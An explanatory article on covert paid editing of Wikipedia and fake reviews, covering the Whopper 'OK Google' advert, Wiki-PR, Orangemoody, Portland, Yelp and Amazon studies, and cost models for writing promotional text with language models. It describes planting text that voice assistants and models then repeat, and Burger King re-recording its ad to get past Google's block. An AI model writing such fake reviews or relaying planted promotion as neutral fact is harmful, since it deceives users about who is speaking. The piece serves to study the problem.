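# Covert paid promotion in encyclopedias and review sites, and how it reaches AI models

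## What is covert commercial advocacy in reference works?

Covert commercial advocacy is the practice of secretly paying for favourable text in a source that people take to be independent. Here, those sources are reference works, places where people look up facts or judgements, above all Wikipedia and review sites where customers rate restaurants, hotels, doctors or software. The practice is older than chatbots, but it now also reaches language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, because they learn from these sites and look things up in them. A 2017 hamburger advertisement already had most of these elements.

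### The Whopper advertisement

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor in the chain's uniform says he has no time to list the Whopper's ingredients, then asks the camera, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The words "OK Google" activate Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, which would answer by reading out the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Viewers who owned one would hear the rest of the advertisement from their own speaker without having asked for it.

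For almost a decade, Wikipedia's Whopper article had opened by identifying the burger as Burger King's signature hamburger. According to the BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia*, an account called "Burger King Corporation" edited the page on 4 April, shortly before the advert launched, adding "America's favourite burger" and "100% beef with no preservatives". Someone quickly restored the old wording. Another account, Fermachado123, inserted a new first sentence describing the flame-grilled patty, the absence of fillers and the toppings. Consumerist's *Wikipedia Editors Condemn Burger King For Edits Related To Google Home Stunt* (2017) notes that the user name resembles that of Fernando Machado, then the company's global head of brand management. A user name proves little by itself, but Burger King told the news agency AP that it had been trying to change the definition back to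 the one it hoped to promote, which comes close to an admission.

A writer for the technology site The Verge altered the Whopper's Wikipedia entry as an experiment, and Google's speaker was reciting the altered text within minutes. Pranksters added cyanide to the ingredients and called the Whopper the "worst hamburger product". Google stopped its devices from responding to the recording. Burger King got past the block by re-recording the line with what its spokeswoman called a "different intonation", and ran the new version on American television. Wikipedia's administrators, volunteers with extra powers, restored the earlier text and locked the page.

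A group of Wikipedia editors (nine according to Marketing Dive, eleven according to Consumerist) then wrote an open letter objecting to "the insertion of ad copy into Wikipedia by corporate employees". The Daily Meal reprinted it in *That Intrusive Burger King Advertisement Made Wikipedia Angry Too*. The signers asked for an apology and a list of any other accounts the company used, and they also asked The Verge and its owner to apologize. *Fernando, governance, and rugby*, a column by Smallbones (2021) in the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, The Signpost, reported that Burger King's side had still not apologized four years later.

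The advertising industry, by contrast, gave the campaign a Grand Prix at Cannes Lions, its best-known awards festival. In its award entry, published by Cannes Lions (2017), the agency explains that it expected Google to intervene, planned around a 24-hour period and kept other versions of the spot ready. It put the value of the coverage in American media at $35 million; Marketing Dive, working from an agency case study, gave $135 million in "earned media", an estimate of what free publicity would have cost to buy. Both figures, and the claim that thousands of speakers read out the ingredients, come from the agency, which wanted credit for the campaign. Smallbones doubts that any customer heard the planted wording, since other people had changed the article before the spot reached television, and the agency offers no count that would settle the question. The company seems to have got its publicity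 mainly from the dispute.

### Paid, undisclosed and merely biased

The terms used here come mostly from Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, which its volunteer editors maintain. An editor has a conflict of interest when an outside role or relationship could reasonably be said to undermine their role of serving the encyclopedia. The relationship may be financial, but it may also be a marriage, a political campaign or a lawsuit. Paid editing is a narrower category, in which the editor receives or expects money, goods or services for the contribution. It becomes undisclosed paid editing when the editor does not declare the employer and the client, as the site's terms of use require. The employer and the client are often different parties. For example, a public relations firm may pay someone to edit an article about one of the firm's customers. Beutler Ink's *Paid Editing on Wikipedia*,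 a guide from a consultancy that advises companies on their articles, warns that a friend who edits at a client's request also acquires a conflict of interest.

Covert commercial advocacy is undisclosed paid editing done for promotion. On review sites, it takes the form of reviews that a business buys, or writes about itself, and presents as customers' opinions.

In disclosed paid editing, a company's representative states who is paying and proposes a change on the article's talk page, a public discussion page attached to every article. A volunteer checks the proposal and, if it is acceptable, makes the edit and records in the log that the text came from a paid editor. Some paid work raises few objections. Museums and archives, for instance, employ "Wikipedians in residence", who may improve coverage of the institution's field but must not do its marketing. Yet disclosure on Wikipedia mostly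 informs other editors, because it doesn't appear in the article itself. According to Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline, when volunteers accept a large amount of a company's text, the company has in effect ghostwritten the article without the readers' knowledge.

Unpaid enthusiasts also write slanted articles, and a fan's praise on a band's page can look just like the work of the band's manager. The guideline treats the two differently because a conflict of interest describes a person's situation, not their state of mind. It compares an editor with a conflict to a judge married to one of the parties, who might rule fairly but should not be hearing the case. Many biased editors, like the fan, have no conflict. A fan may lose interest or meet other fans who disagree, while a paid editor has a client to satisfy and can bill for the time spent arguing. The guideline warns volunteers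 that some paid editors may be submitting their own talk-page posts as evidence to justify their fees.

Plain advertising can be one-sided because the audience knows who is speaking. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, regards an advertisement as deceptive if it imitates something such as a news report so that it appears to come from an impartial source. By that test, a promotional sentence can mislead even when it is true, and the ingredients that Fermachado123 listed may well have been accurate.

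The Whopper edits were only partly covert. One account carried the company's name and the other apparently its marketing chief's, so anyone who opened the article's history could guess the source, although neither account had made the required declaration. People listening at home had no such clue. Professionals are usually more careful, and the press has reported conflict-of-interest editing by many other organisations, including the public relations firm Portland Communications.

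### How Wikipedia and review sites work

Wikipedia has no staff of writers. Almost anyone can edit almost any article, and changes usually go live without prior approval. Several features help keep this open system working. The software stores every version of every page, along with the account or address that made each change, so readers can compare any two versions and undo an edit in seconds. Text must be verifiable in published, reliable sources, which excludes an editor's own opinions. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, a subject needs "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject" to qualify for an article, so a company's press releases and website do not count.

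Under these rules, a promoter's text must sound neutral, or someone will delete it. It must cite independent coverage, which gives the promoter a reason to generate some. It must also avoid notice, since the main defence is the attention of other people. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI*, from early 2026, gives Wikipedia's size as over 65 million articles in more than 300 languages, with nearly 250,000 editors active in a month, where a single edit counts as active. That is about 260 articles per active editor, and the work is not evenly divided. The Whopper page got a rapid response in a week when a national advertisement pointed to it, but nothing similar sends volunteers to the article on a mid-sized software company.

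Reviewers on a review site post separate entries and ratings that other reviewers cannot edit, so there is no shared text to dispute. Most readers mainly notice the average score, the number of reviews, and the position in a list. A promoter can therefore influence readers by posting enough fake reviews to change these figures, without having to persuade other contributors. If a restaurant has 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, ten fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.0. If it has 500 reviews, the same ten raise it to only about 3.53, a change few readers would notice. New and small businesses therefore benefit most from fake reviews, as does anyone able to post them in bulk.

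Wikipedia and review sites also differ in who moderates them. On Wikipedia, volunteers argue in public about what stays, and outsiders can study the log. On a review site, the company that owns the platform decides which reviews appear, in what order, and which ones count toward the score. It can see information that readers cannot, such as the device or payment behind an account. It generally keeps its filtering methods secret so that cheats cannot adapt to them, but this also means outsiders rarely learn what it removed or missed.

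### How a model takes in a reference page

A language model can absorb such a page in two ways, at very different times.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The developer gathers an enormous collection of text, much of it copied from the web, and has the model predict it piece by piece. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the real text more probable. The model learns grammar and style, and also associations between names and descriptions, but it keeps no link to the pages they came from. If a flattering sentence is in Wikipedia on the day the developer copies the site, the model may learn from it even if a volunteer deletes it the next morning.

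In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer uses example answers and ratings to teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions. This changes how the model responds, but it builds on the associations the model learned in pretraining, and nobody checks those one by one to find out whether someone paid for them.

Retrieval happens while a finished system is answering a question. The system turns the question into a search, fetches some pages, and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model writes its reply from both, and its parameters don't change. Google Home did something simpler in 2017, when it fetched a passage and read it aloud. The Verge heard its edit from the speaker minutes after making it. Retrieval can pick up a planted sentence very quickly and will usually drop it soon after an editor removes it. An association learned in pretraining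 lasts as long as the model does, unless later training overwrites it.

Both routes run through Wikipedia. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, partly blames a fall in human visitors on people getting its content from chatbots that learned from its articles and search engines that summarise them. The Foundation also maintains that a model's answers become less accurate when developers leave Wikipedia out. It has a financial interest in this claim because it sells convenient access to large users, but those customers seem to agree. Techdirt lists Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among them.

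Estimates of how often AI answers cite Wikipedia are less reliable. Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* repeats a count by the communications firm 5W, in which Wikipedia made up around 8% of citations in a set of 680 million and more than 18% in a smaller set. The wide gap between the two sets suggests that the figure depends heavily on which questions the AI is asked. Both firms also work in communications and gain when clients worry about their Wikipedia pages.

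Covert promotion appeals to advertisers because people discount an advertisement when they know its purpose. They do not discount an encyclopedia in the same way, because they expect its writers to be independent of the subject. The Whopper agency described its trick as turning a 15-second commercial into a 30-second one. Burger King paid for the first half, and the second came free from Wikipedia. A language model may obscure the origin further by restating a promotional sentence from Wikipedia in its own words, perhaps with a link to the article but with no mention of the company behind it. A user who would have been wary of the company's website has little reason to be wary of the model's answer.

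### The dispute over open paid editing

People who condemn hidden paid editing disagree about whether it is acceptable when fully disclosed. Defenders of disclosed paid editing point to the errors and gaps that volunteers leave. Gregory Kohs, who founded a business in 2006 to write Wikipedia entries for companies, complained that around 130 of the Fortune 1,000, a list of America's largest firms, had no article at all. When Microsoft offered an engineer, Rick Jelliffe, money in 2007 to edit articles about technical standards, it said that the articles contained inaccuracies and that its attempts to interest volunteers had failed. Jelliffe said he accepted because he wanted the information to be right. On this view, an edit should be judged by its text and sources, regardless of who made it. Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline partly supports this view, since it allows people to fix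 obvious errors about themselves.

Critics among the volunteers take the opposing view that paid contributions will never be compatible with the neutrality policy, according to the Australian university QUT. The guideline states that paid advocacy "invariably reflects the interests of the client or employer". The objection applies even if each sentence is accurate, because slant comes largely from what is included and what is left out. A paid draft can omit a lawsuit, or bury it under harmless detail about products and awards, and a volunteer who only verifies the sentences supplied will find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the volunteer must do independent research, without pay, into what the draft is missing.

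Wikipedia has never fully settled how to treat paid editing. In November 2013 its editors debated three proposals on the subject and rejected all of them, according to Wikipedia's commercial editing essay. The following year the Wikimedia Foundation required disclosure, having already called undisclosed paid advocacy a "black hat practice" that could damage trust, according to infoDOCKET's *Changes at Wikimedia* (2014). Disclosed paid editing remained allowed but unwelcome. Paid editors may request changes, and volunteers may decline to make them.

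## How did paid editing and fake reviews work before chatbots?

Firms sold covert editing long before chatbots could write the text, offering clients a way around volunteer editors' refusals. *Wiki-PR's extensive network of clandestine paid advocacy exposed* (The ed17, 2013), an article in The Signpost, traces the trade in paid editing to Gregory Kohs's 2006 firm, MyWikiBiz. Kohs charged $49 to $99 for an article and accepted only companies that met eligibility rules modelled on Wikipedia's own. He ran the business openly, and Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, soon blocked him. Some later firms charged far more and concealed which accounts they used.

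### Wiki-PR

Wiki-PR opened in San Francisco in February 2011 and later moved to Texas. It had about 25 in-house staff, most of them in sales. Freelancers found through the online staffing sites oDesk and Elance did the writing. One reported on Glassdoor, where workers review their employers, that the job paid $9 an hour. Another complained of being told not to mention Elance or work for hire.

In 2011 Wiki-PR charged about $500 for an article. By 2013 the price had reached $2,000 or more, depending on the size of the client, and for another $99 a month the firm would police new edits to the page. It also offered translation and "crisis editing" for companies caught in a dispute. Other reports put the prices lower. The Next Web's *Wikimedia threatens PR firm with court for reportedly charging $1,000* (2013) cites a figure of up to $1,000 an article, while Vuelio's *Wikipedia threatens PR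 firm with legal action*, a post on a company blog, gives $500 to $1,000 plus $50 a month. These figures may describe different customers, since the firm raised its rates quickly and charged large clients more.

Writing probably made up a small share of the price. If a contractor earning $9 an hour took twenty hours to write an article, the wages would be $180, less than a tenth of the $2,000 price. The twenty hours are a guess and the wage comes from one anonymous post, but the estimate would have to be far too low for writing to have been the main expense. The ed17, openly speculating, estimated that 2,000 clients buying one article each would bring in $4 million, plus about $200,000 a month if they all took the monitoring service.

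Wiki-PR claimed on its website to have more than 12,000 clients. Its head of sales, Adam Masonbrink, announced on Twitter that Priceline.com and Viacom were among the newest. The firm sent thousands of unsolicited emails to find customers, and told one recipient that its competitors were already getting onto Wikipedia.

Many buyers lost their articles because volunteers judged the subjects not notable and deleted the pages. Simon Owens, a reporter for the Daily Dot, wrote to a few dozen companies whose articles the network had created, and four replied. They told him they had hired Wiki-PR without knowing that it broke Wikipedia's rules. One had asked the firm why its page had vanished and received an answer that it called "obviously a lie". Four replies are a small sample, and unhappy customers may have been more likely to reply. Volunteers also found references whose labels suggested reporting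 by CNN or Yahoo, but which linked to sections of those sites where members of the public published their own articles.

Wikipedia's investigators attributed 323 accounts to Wiki-PR and suspected another 84. Editors call such accounts sockpuppets, meaning several accounts that one person or firm runs and presents as independent people. The investigators named the network Morning277 after the first account they discovered, but Mike Wood, another paid editor, told International Business Times that this account was his and that he had no relation with Wiki-PR. Wood admitted that he had used several accounts to create articles and that Wikipedia had blocked him for it. He said accounts from rival businesses turned up on the same articles because clients sometimes hired several paid editors, for instance when the first one disappointed them. He would not discuss which edits he had made, so outsiders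 cannot check how much of the network was his. If he is right, the 323 accounts belonged to at least two businesses.

Wiki-PR stayed in business after it was exposed in October 2013. Volunteers voted to ban it from the English Wikipedia. To return, it had to list every account it had used and every article it had taken money for, and pledge to work only through disclosed accounts. The following month, the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. The lawyers wrote that Wiki-PR had admitted it was still marketing paid advocacy despite the ban, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wikimedia asks editing firm to stop changes to Wikipedia*.

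The firm's chief executive, Jordan French, told news outlets that it was working with the Foundation to "sort this out". *Foundation to Wiki-PR* (The ed17 and Tony1, 2013) quotes the Foundation's Matthew Roth rejecting any suggestion that they were negotiating. The firm said it did "paid editing and not paid advocacy", and maintained on its website that it didn't edit Wikipedia pages directly. MediaPost reported the lawyers' complaint that Wiki-PR's business took up the time of volunteers, who had to keep searching for false accounts and suspending them. The Foundation introduced its disclosure requirement in June 2014.

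In the discussion under The Signpost's article, the Wikipedia editor HJ Mitchell argued that the site had partly created the market for paid editing, because requests for new articles sat in a backlog, reviewers rejected submissions that deserved to pass, and companies that asked for help received links to policy pages. Another editor, Gigs, answered that many millions of people qualified for an article under the existing standards, too many for any request service to handle. Wiki-PR's results also count against Mitchell's explanation. A better request process would have helped companies that deserved an article, but it would have turned away the many Wiki-PR clients whose pages volunteers deleted as not notable, and those clients would still have had a reason to pay someone.

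### Orangemoody

The Orangemoody network, which investigators named after the first paid editor they identified, found customers among people whose proposed text Wikipedia reviewers had declined. Its members offered to place the text for a price, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Identifies, Bans Blackhat Editors*. Some of them posed as representatives of Wikipedia. *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits (Update)* (2015) reports that the volunteers who led the inquiry believed some of the tactics might amount to extortion.

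Wikipedia published a list of the scheme's typical signs. These included complaints that a particular administrator had demanded money, and that an article was facing deletion even though its subject had paid. Both would make sense if the sellers were posing as real administrators, who can delete pages. Someone whose draft had just been refused would have had little way to tell whether the offer was official.

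This business cost less to run than Wiki-PR. A declined draft identifies someone who wants an article and supplies text for it, so the network could operate with a much smaller sales force and less writing. Both firms sought out customers, but Wiki-PR sent mass emails, while Orangemoody chose people whose drafts had just been declined and who were often new to the site. *Wikipedia Editors Uncover Extortion Scam* (2015) quotes Andrew Lih, who writes about Wikipedia and thought this recruiting set Orangemoody apart because Wiki-PR's customers had approached the firm themselves. Wiki-PR's mass emails make that contrast too strong.

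After weeks of investigation, Wikipedia editors blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles, most of them promotional pages about businesses, business people or artists (Price, 2015, *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing*, citing the IDG News Service). The articles contained biased information, unattributed material and possible copyright violations, which suggests that the network did little research. The network also used accounts to insert promotional links into other pages.

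The Foundation announced the blocks itself on 31 August 2015. The Signpost (2015) noted that many of the news reports that followed largely summarized the Foundation's blog post, and that one of the post's two writers was The ed17, who had covered Wiki-PR for the newspaper two years earlier. A journalist broke the Wiki-PR story in 2013, and the Foundation took almost two weeks to respond. Its quick announcement in 2015 gave it more control over the coverage, but it also means that much of the public record on Orangemoody comes from a single source. That source is clear about the number of accounts and articles, but much less clear about what the victims paid and how long the network had been running before the investigation.

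### Portland Communications and Web3 Consulting

Portland Communications is a London public relations agency and political consultancy that employed 490 people in 2022. Tim Allan, a former adviser to Tony Blair, founded it in 2001, and the American marketing group Omnicom later bought a majority stake. Portland advises governments, companies and prominent individuals, so Wikipedia work could only be a small part of its business.

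Portland's first known trouble with Wikipedia came in January 2012. The British MP Tom Watson discovered that the firm had tried to remove references to Stella Artois, a client's lager, from a page listing the meanings of "wife-beater", a British nickname for the beer. Someone at Portland's offices had also changed the articles on another client, the Kazakh bank BTA, and on its former head, Mukhtar Ablyazov. Portland did not deny the edits but argued that it had made them transparently and within Wikipedia's policies.

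Claire Wilmot's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, January 2026) reported that Portland had paid others to edit Wikipedia for its clients. The article drew on 14 anonymous industry insiders, including seven from Portland who described the role of a subcontractor, Web3 Consulting. Wilmot also identified a network of 26 accounts that appeared to have a single operator. Wikipedia's volunteers blocked the first account in 2020 and banned the whole network in 2024, on suspicion of paid editing.

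One of the articles was about the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), an agricultural programme funded by the Gates Foundation. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* reports that the edits removed criticism of the organisation and independent evaluations of its performance. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, but its account of the edits follows Wilmot's. Editors have since reversed the changes. According to Wilmot, other edits played down criticism of Qatar's human rights record before the 2022 football World Cup and altered details of a dispute over Libya's sovereign wealth fund.

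Portland replied that it did not endorse editing Wikipedia pages, that the practice had never been widespread among its employees, and that current staff did not do it. The last two points concern employees, but the allegation is that outsiders made the edits. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations, the British professional body, criticised the alleged practice. It had published guidance against clandestine editing in June 2012, a few months after the Stella Artois affair.

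Wikipedia's bans came before the Bureau's report and support the claim that the 26 accounts belonged together, but they don't show who paid. The evidence of who paid is weaker because it comes mainly from insiders, who may well have had good reason to stay anonymous but whose testimony readers can't check.

This network had 26 accounts, less than a tenth as many as Wiki-PR's or Orangemoody's, yet four years passed between the first blocks and the full ban. The difference is probably due to what each network sold. Wiki-PR and Orangemoody sold new articles, often about subjects that did not qualify for one, and a volunteer could remove everything a client had bought by deleting the article. Clients like AGRA already had articles that nobody would think of deleting. Changing the emphasis of such an article takes few accounts and is much harder to spot.

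Nobody has published what the subcontractor earned. One indication of fees in this part of the market is that Qatar hired Portland in 2014 for $150,000 to run a campaign aimed at the US Congress and federal agencies. That contract was for political communications, but Wiki-PR's $2,000 would have been a small expense for a client spending that much.

### What Yelp's filter showed

A fake review is a much smaller purchase than a paid encyclopedia edit, and businesses buy so many that economists can study them statistically. For *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas collected more than 300,000 reviews of Boston-area restaurants from Yelp, where customers rate local businesses. Yelp's software excludes reviews it considers suspicious from a business's rating, but at the time of the study readers could still see them on a separate page. Luca and Zervas included these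 filtered reviews in their data and used them as a stand-in for fakes.

Yelp had filtered roughly 16% of the reviews. The filtered reviews had more extreme ratings than the published ones, both high and low, and their share had grown over time. A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews when it had few reviews altogether or had recently received bad ones. This fits the fact that each new review changes the average more when there are few others. Chain restaurants had fewer suspicious favourable reviews, and they have less to gain from a high score because diners already know what to expect. Restaurants facing more competition also received more suspicious one-star reviews, which Luca and Zervas took as a sign that some owners were attacking their rivals.

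These findings depend on how well Yelp's filter separates fake reviews from real ones. The filter surely flags some honest reviews and misses some careful fakes. Errors spread evenly across restaurants would blur the patterns but not create them. If the filter were stricter with restaurants that have few reviews, however, it could produce the result by itself. Luca and Zervas therefore turned to a separate set of businesses that Yelp had caught trying to buy reviews in a sting operation, so they did not have to rely on the filter. This evidence supported their main findings.

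The study explains who has a motive to cheat, but not what a review costs. To find out, researchers had to look at the places where sellers and reviewers met.

### Buying reviews for Amazon

Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), studied sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Research assistants visited the groups every week from October 2019 to June 2020 and randomly sampled about 1,500 of the products on offer. The researchers tracked those products' ratings, reviews, sales rank, prices and advertising on Amazon. For comparison, they also tracked the two products that appeared most often beside each one in Amazon's search results around the time of its first Facebook post.

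*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), a follow-up study, found about 23 such groups a day between March and October 2020. On average, each group had 16,000 members, and sellers posted 568 requests a day in it. That is about 13,000 requests a day and 368,000 memberships in total, though the number of separate people was certainly lower.

For the 2021 study *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*, researchers interviewed paid reviewers, whom they call "jennies". The reviewers belonged to an average of six Facebook groups, and one belonged to 25. Three quarters had come into the business through targeted advertisements on Facebook. Anyone who clicked on one offer of free products soon saw more of them, and then similar ones on Instagram, which has the same owner. The agents who placed the advertisements could use Facebook's data about its users to reach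 people likely to accept. Facebook took down most of the groups after Amazon filed a lawsuit.

The payment was mostly the product itself. A reviewer bought the item on Amazon at the normal price, posted a five-star review and then received a refund from the seller. Some sellers added a commission of a few dollars. The refund looks expensive but overstates the seller's loss, because the seller has also just made a sale. If the price is P, Amazon keeps a share f of it, the item costs C to make and deliver, and the commission is k, then one review costs the seller

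f × P + C + k

before sales tax and payment fees. Take an invented example: a $25 gadget that costs $8 to make and deliver, a 15% fee to Amazon and a $5 commission. The review costs $3.75 + $8 + $5, or $16.75. Goods that are cheap to make and sell at a high markup are therefore the cheapest to promote in this way. The purchase also counts as a sale, and that in itself can help a product's sales rank.

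He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio found that the average rating and the number of reviews rose when sellers started recruiting reviewers, but the gain in rating was short-lived. The effect on sales was harder to measure because a seller who buys reviews may also be advertising or cutting prices in the same week. The researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, so sellers who recruited then made the same effort but kept less of the benefit. Comparing them with sellers who recruited at other times helped separate the effect of the ratings from that of the sellers' other activities. The researchers concluded that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

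Amazon eventually deleted a large share of the reviews, but on average only after more than 100 days, when the seller had already made the extra sales. Wiki-PR's clients had paid for permanent pages, so a Wikipedia article that was deleted after the same period would have been poor value for them.

Sherry He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, most sharply for young products. This is evidence against the argument that good new products need a few fake reviews to get started because shoppers avoid products without reviews. If bought reviews usually served that purpose, real customers would have confirmed the praise and ratings would have held up. The products with bought reviews varied widely, and some already had many reviews and high ratings.

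The researchers saw sellers in the Facebook groups buying only positive reviews, while Luca and Zervas inferred that some restaurants post fake negative reviews of each other. Perhaps the number of competitors explains the difference. A restaurant with one close rival may win the customers that rival loses, but an Amazon seller who damages one of many similar products shares the gain with the sellers of the others. It is equally possible that Amazon sellers arranged attacks somewhere the researchers did not look.

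### Costs compared

None of these businesses disclosed its finances, so the table combines prices that clients paid with costs that reporters or researchers uncovered. The Yelp and Amazon rows describe many unconnected businesses.

| Case | Writing | Accounts | Sources | Monitoring | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PR, 2011–2013 | Clients paid $500, later $2,000 or more, per article; one freelancer reported $9 an hour | 323, and 84 suspected; ownership partly in dispute | Some citizen journalism under the labels of CNN or Yahoo | Clients paid $99 a month, or $50 by another report | None |
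| Orangemoody, 2015 | Little, where the customer's declined draft already existed; fees unclear | 381 | Some unattributed or possibly copied material | Unclear; some complaints concerned deletion after payment | None |
| Portland and Web3 Consulting, blocked 2020–2024 | Subcontractor's fee, amount unknown | 26 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Yelp restaurants | Price not measured | Not counted | None needed | Not measured | Not measured |
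| Amazon sellers, 2019–2020 | Sometimes a commission of a few dollars | The reviewers' own | None needed | Not measured | Refund of the full price, which the seller partly recovered through the sale |

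## What does cheap text change in the economics?

A language model can do the writing, which was probably one of the smaller costs in Wiki-PR's business. How much this saves a seller depends on writing's share of the total cost, which differs greatly between an encyclopedia article and a short review.

### The cost of a placement that survives

Suppose that a seller pays for five things on each attempt: writing the text, accounts to post it from, sources to back it up, monitoring once it is online, and an expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. Volunteers or filters will remove some of the placements. If a fraction q of them survives, the seller needs on average 1/q attempts for each success, so:

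cost per surviving placement = (writing + accounts + sources + monitoring + expected penalty) / q

The table shows this calculation for three cases, counting an article as surviving if it lasts a year and a review if it lasts three months. The figures are illustrative except for the wage of $9 an hour, which a Wiki-PR freelancer reported.

The encyclopedia article takes twenty hours to write. The seller also spends $400 on independent press coverage and an hour a month watching the page, and has an 8% risk of losing $2,000 in refunds and blocked accounts. For the verified review, the seller pays for the reviewer's purchase of the $25 gadget from the previous section's example. The purchase shows that the reviewer is a customer, much as a citation shows that a claim has support, so its $11.75 cost is counted under sources. The reviewer's $5 commission covers five minutes of writing and the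 use of their account. The open review, on a site where anyone can post, takes the same five minutes but needs no purchase.

| | Encyclopedia article | Review with a verified purchase | Review anyone can post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | $180 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Accounts | $50 | $4.25 | $0.10 |
| Sources | $400 | $11.75 | $0 |
| Monitoring | $110 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Expected penalty | $160 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
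| Total per attempt | $900 | $18.00 | $1.00 |
| Chance of survival | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| **Cost per survivor, by hand** | **$1,800** | **$30.00** | **$2.00** |
| Writing with a model | $10 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| **Cost per survivor, with a model** | **$1,460** | **$28.77** | **$0.52** |

The $10 for the model-written article pays mostly for an hour of a person's time to check it. Nobody checks the reviews.

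Writing makes up 20% of the cost of the article, 4% of the verified review and 75% of the open review, and using a language model cuts each total by almost exactly that share. Other reasonable estimates would change these percentages, but only very different ones would change their order. For example, typing the verified review takes five minutes, which will always cost little compared with buying the gadget.

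Cheap text also changes how many removals a seller can tolerate. If model-written articles survive less often than handwritten ones, the saving from using a model disappears once survival falls from 50% to 41%. For verified reviews, it disappears when survival falls from 60% to just under 58%. A seller of open reviews still breaks even at 13% survival, and so has good reason to post in bulk rather than write carefully.

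### Paying a person to check the drafts

A seller can have a person review a model's drafts instead of writing by hand or posting the model's output unchecked. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) calculates what this costs for the short social media posts that influence operations put out in large numbers. Influence operations are campaigns that try to sway public opinion, often through false accounts.

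If a worker earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Press reports on Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts, which gives an average of 44 cents a post. When a language model does the drafting, the worker reads each draft and either approves it, perhaps after a light edit, or throws it away. Musser's formula needs three more quantities. The worker checks drafts α times as fast as they could write posts, the model's owner charges a fee IC for each draft, and a share p of the drafts is usable. Then:

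cost per usable post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

Unusable drafts raise the cost of each usable one, just as removed placements raise the cost of each one that survives.

In the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 and writes 15 posts an hour, so a handwritten post costs about 36 cents. If the worker can check a model's drafts six times as fast, each draft costs about 7 cents, 6 for checking and 1 for the model. A usable post then costs 14 cents if half the drafts are usable, and the model breaks even with handwriting if 19% are. Musser also drew 10,000 random combinations from the full ranges, some with much slower checkers. The break-even point averaged 25% and fell between 12% and 51% in 95% of cases. With 75% of drafts usable, the cost per post fell by more than two-thirds, saving about $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts.

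Several inputs to Musser's calculation are weak. The wages come from a few job advertisements and news reports about one country's operations. The speed of checking accounts for most of the uncertainty in the break-even point, and Musser had to estimate it from studies of programmers who accept or reject suggested code. The calculation also covers only the text, and Musser notes that maintaining a large set of false accounts often costs more than producing the content. If accounts cost four times as much as text, a 70% saving on text reduces the total cost by only 14%.

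Musser also estimated how much AI companies could raise the cost by watching for abuse and blocking users, with each block taking up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If propagandists had no other model to use, a company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make them go back to writing by hand. If they could download a slightly worse model for free, they would switch to it at a much lower detection rate, and monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the ten-million-post campaign, or 7 cents a post. For a seller of reviews, the threat of losing access to one chatbot therefore adds little to the expected penalty.

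### Prices and models since 2023

Musser's prices and assumptions about model quality are now out of date. The calculation used GPT-4 at 6 cents per thousand tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, so a forty-token post cost about a quarter of a cent. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at a hundredth of that price for output, according to the price history in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026). By 2026 a whole news-style article cost 1.45 cents on average, according to *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written misinformation. Averages for the study's seven models ranged from 0.13 cents for Grok-4.1-Fast to 4.34 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures leave out requests that the models refused, but models should refuse to write flattering company profiles less often than false news.

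Lower fees for generating text barely affect Musser's result, because the fee was only one cent of the seven that each draft cost. If the fee drops to zero, the break-even share at the middle of the ranges falls from 19% to 17%.

Better models matter more. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines can tell model-written fake product reviews from real ones, which suggests that nearly every draft of a short review is now usable. With p close to 1 and a negligible fee, the formula gives a saving of 1 − 1/α, or between 50% and 90% for the checking speeds Musser considered. If the drafts are that reliable, the seller may also stop paying the checker, leaving only the fee. In 2023, Musser thought most operations would still want a person to look at each post.

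Lerman and colleagues tested whether price or quality matters more in practice. They obtained 13.8 million company reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a review site that marks some reviews as verified because they are linked to a confirmed transaction or experience. For each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut a price or released a model, they compared verified and unverified reviews in the seven days before and after. Verified reviews served as the comparison group because they are harder to fake.

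After these dates, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones. Their share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and their share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points, with the strongest effect three to five days later. New models, not price cuts, drove the change. This fits Musser's calculation, in which the quality of the drafts matters far more than the fee.

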